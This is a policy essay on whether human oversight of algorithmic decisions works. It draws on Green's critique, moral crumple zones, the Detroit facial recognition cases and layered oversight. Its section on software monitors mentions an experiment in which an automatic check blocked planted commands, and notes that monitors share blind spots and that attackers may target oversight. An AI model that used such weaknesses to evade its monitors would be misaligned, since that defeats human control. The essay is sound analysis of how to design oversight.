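An employer may improve the quota, the software and the training and still find that its reviewers miss half of the errors planted to test them. It then has to decide whether their review justifies using the system. Lawmakers have to make the same decision, usually without test results.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that the law should not treat human oversight as a safeguard until someone has shown that it works. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American tools that predict crime or child neglect.

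| What the policy relies on | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | An organisation can avoid them by adding a person who approves everything |
| A person's discretion to depart from the output | 14 | People often override the wrong outputs |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and people struggle to do what it seems to require |

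Much of his evidence comes from experiments like those on automation bias, but some comes from police and courts. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

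Green's second argument is that oversight rules help faulty systems gain acceptance. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He also sees little evidence that adding a judge made the score safe if the court did not trust it on its own.

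The first argument is a strong one against relying on overseers, but it does not show that they are useless. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports an audit of Michigan's unemployment agency, which found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings its software made alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a person had reviewed them. The gap may not be entirely due to the reviewers, because the cases they reviewed may have been different to begin with. An agency should not use a system whose fraud findings are wrong 44 per cent of the time even after review, as Green would argue, but removing the reviewers would probably have made things worse.

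### Evidence first, then public approval

Green wants to replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would have to publish a written justification and get approval before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For others, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. To be trusted, an algorithm would need rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the actual task, a sound way of measuring the outcome, and public access to its code, training data and development process. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could do most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of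 discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, the agency could not use it. In the remaining cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

The agency would then have to test people and algorithm together. It would start with experiments on members of the public, which are quick and can reveal where the collaboration fails, and then run experiments with the staff who do the job. It could go ahead only if the results suggested that the algorithm improves staff decisions and that staff can do the oversight the agency expects of them. It would also need a plan for monitoring staff and algorithm afterwards, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

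Green's model for local approval is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments must report publicly on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the City Council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final decision responds to them.

This would close a gap, since Green found no policy that required testing people and the algorithm together before use. But the proposal leaves open how large an improvement has to be. If caseworkers decide 85 per cent of test claims correctly alone and 88 per cent with a tool, but catch only a third of the tool's errors, the agency could call the result a success or a failure. Test results may also go out of date when the provider updates the tool, and a council may approve a harmful system because voters like it. Private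 employers and insurers have no council to approve their systems, although a regulator could still require them to run the experiments.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Green also objects that oversight rules shift responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

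One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. The official report listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the pilots' training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of this to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the failure is attributed to the pilot. A provider that had supplied everything on Article 14's list could similarly attribute a missed error to the overseer.

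The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit is a useful test of whether the law should rely on individual overseers. Police arrested Williams, a Black man, for shoplifting after facial recognition wrongly matched him to the suspect. The companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief called the work "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they introduced a system known to have low accuracy on Black faces. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

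But the detective had more control than Elish's definition allows. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2024), which the American Civil Liberties Union helped bring for Williams, even a basic check of his whereabouts would have shown that he was driving home from work outside Detroit. Williams sued the city and the police chief as well as the detective, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The case settled for $300,000, and Detroit police now say they will not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match or a photo line-up based on one, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*.

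That woman, Porcha Woodruff, had a different result. Facial recognition picked out her photo, police put it in a line-up, and a carjacking victim chose it. She sued the city and a detective. The city left the case by agreement in November 2024, leaving only the detective, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The judge found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled for the detective because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The ruling protected the nearest person this time and left Woodruff with nobody to hold to account.

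Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and the Detroit cases support keeping the two separate, though they can still coincide. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief similarly suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

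A fairer rule would tie an overseer's liability to what that person could have done. Crootof, Kaminski and Price think it is legitimate to hold people responsible when they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Green would not give operators complete immunity, but would reduce their responsibility if the agency should not have used the system or could not reasonably expect anyone to oversee it. By these standards, the detective who did not check where Williams had been deserves some blame, while a Polish job adviser with four minutes per interview deserves much less. The AI Act puts its oversight duties on organisations, but it does not stop employers from disciplining overseers or victims from suing them under other laws.

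### What is the person there for?

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it prevents harm. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers put people in the loop for at least nine reasons and seldom say which. Some of those reasons do not depend on catching errors.

| Purpose | If the overseer catches few errors |
|---|---|
| Correct mistakes and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Mostly fails, though a few serious catches may be worth the cost |
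| Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Uncertain, because this takes different skills |
| Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Can survive if the person understands the decision |
| Respect the dignity of the person affected | Disputed |
| Provide someone who is answerable | A name remains, but blaming that person may be unfair |
| Show that the authorities have done something | Survives, even if the oversight is worthless |
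| Slow the system down | Survives |
| Preserve jobs | Survives |
| Help people deal with the system | Survives |

The dignity argument is disputed because it has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, while the weak one requires the person to do something, such as listen or let the claimant challenge the decision. A caseworker who spends ten minutes hearing how an illness affects someone's work may satisfy the weak version even if she would never spot a scoring error. The Cigna doctors who signed denials in 1.2 seconds could satisfy only the strong version, and it is hard to see how they showed patients any respect.

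An overseer may also make a decision more acceptable without making it more accurate. Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite research in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI played a larger part in them, although the source of the data mattered far more. An overseer who cannot explain how the system reached its result can only make up a justification afterwards, which may discourage someone from appealing against a mistake.

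Slow human review protects people in some cases and harms them in others. Before Robodebt, an officer had to examine each file, which limited the number of debt investigations. The same delay would hurt someone waiting for a first benefit payment.

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto criticise the AI Act for presuming that overseers have "almost superhuman capacities". They also question trusting people over machines just because human flaws are familiar, because this can protect bad practices and rule out better automated ones. They suggest that the EU define oversight, intervention and review consistently across its digital laws. Stating the purpose of the overseer's role would also make it possible to test. Planting errors can show whether an overseer corrects mistakes, but if the purpose is to give reasons, it would make more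 sense to check whether applicants received an explanation they could use to challenge the decision.

### One layer among several

Gaube and colleagues, who met in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, accept much of this criticism. They cite Green and Elish, and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and turn overseers into scapegoats. But they see these problems as reasons to design oversight better, as part of a larger system for managing risk.

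They propose at least three layers of human oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer looks for declining accuracy across many scans, and a compliance officer can require the developer to retrain the model. In the hiring experiments, reviewers passed along a bias that no single decision revealed. With oversight divided this way, someone who sees thousands of decisions together can find such a pattern, so the hiring manager no longer has to.

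Each layer works only if overseers can detect and interpret the right information and intervene while it can still help. Gaube and colleagues admit that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems in which many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them. Adding people can also cause problems. When the group applied its framework to hiring, it found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

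Data-protection authorities take a similar position. In 2018 the EU's joint working party of regulators said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the EDPS has since published a checklist that includes many of the necessary working conditions. The EDPS also warns about systems that need frequent intervention, much as Green argues that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that needs many overrides. Green and the authorities differ mainly over the burden of proof. Green assumes that oversight fails until an agency shows otherwise, while the authorities generally accept oversight if the organisation meets their conditions, and the organisation often judges for itself whether it does.

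A mediocre overseer can be valuable as one safeguard among several, as long as the others stay as strong as before. Suppose a system would make 500 errors in 10,000 decisions. Testing before use removes some of them, an overseer catches 40 per cent of the rest, and later audits correct 20 per cent of what is left.

| | After testing | After the overseer | After audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough testing, no overseer | 250 | 250 | 200 |
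| Thorough testing and an overseer | 250 | 150 | 120 |
| Weak testing and an overseer | 450 | 270 | 216 |

The overseer prevents 80 errors if testing stays thorough. If the agency tests less because it expects a person to catch the mistakes, the result is slightly worse than having no overseer. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Green and the Dagstuhl group disagree over whether oversight rules weaken other protections. Green believes they do. His examples of officials using human discretion to defend doubtful systems support this view, but they do not measure how much less testing those systems received.

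### Software that checks the software

Another option is to have a second program check every output while people examine a sample. The program does not get tired, so it checks the ten-thousandth case in the same way as the first. It can also do much better than people at some tasks. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automatic check blocked far more commands than the paid testers did.

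One objection is that someone must then oversee the monitor. The monitor may miss the same errors as the system it checks, especially if both learned from similar data. Gaube and colleagues ask organisations to document how their oversight tools can fail, for example because data arrives late. They also note that attackers may target the oversight itself.

Overseeing a monitor is still easier than checking every decision in real time. Staff can work at their own pace and, because software doesn't tire, they can test it with thousands of seeded errors. But they need to sample the cases it clears as well as those it flags. Suppose a monitor clears 9,500 decisions in a week and staff carefully recheck 300 of them at random. If they find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the cleared decisions are wrong, which still allows for up to 95 errors. If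 staff notice only 70 per cent of the errors in the cases they recheck, that limit rises to about 136.

Sampling measures the system's errors well, but it doesn't help a person whose case is outside the sample. In the UK, that person would have to rely on the safeguards for solely automated decisions. Sampling is therefore easier to defend for decisions that an organisation can easily reverse than for an arrest or the loss of someone's income.

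### What would happen to the overseers?

Each of these positions would change the overseers' jobs as well as the decisions. In the earlier staffing example, proper review of 600 applications a day took 12 people. If software checked every application and people read only a random sample of 50, one reviewer could do the work in five hours. The other 11 would no longer face an impossible quota, but they might lose their jobs.

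Green's proposal need not have that effect. In three of his four combinations, people would by default decide without the algorithm, which would keep caseworkers employed and give them more to do than approve outputs. The risk to disabled staff comes from the tests. If an agency tests screen-reader users on software that doesn't work with a screen reader, it may conclude that they cannot oversee the system and give the role to someone else or to a machine. Public review would give them a chance to object, but only if they can read the agency's report and take part in the meeting.

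Layered oversight could give disabled staff more choice. Someone who cannot respond to a live alarm in three seconds may be very good at finding patterns in a month of decisions. But an employer could also use the framework's conditions, such as whether a person can detect the relevant information, to exclude people. That test is fair only if the employer has first provided the information in a form the person can use.

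Removing the individual role would also take away staff members' say in how the system treats people. Polish advisers knew that homelessness kept people out of work, although the official list of obstacles left it out. A designer who looked only at the totals might never have learned this. An organisation that moves to sampling could keep some of that knowledge by letting front-line staff stop a decision or report a recurring fault, even if they no longer approve every case.

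Keeping the role without support harms overseers in ways the official record doesn't show. For example, a blind caseworker whose screen reader never announces a warning and a sighted colleague who has one minute per case might both approve a wrong decision to stop someone's benefits. The log would show only their names and clicks, and a manager could blame either of them. To judge them fairly, the manager would also need a record of their quotas, the time they had, the warnings that reached them and any complaints they had made about the software.
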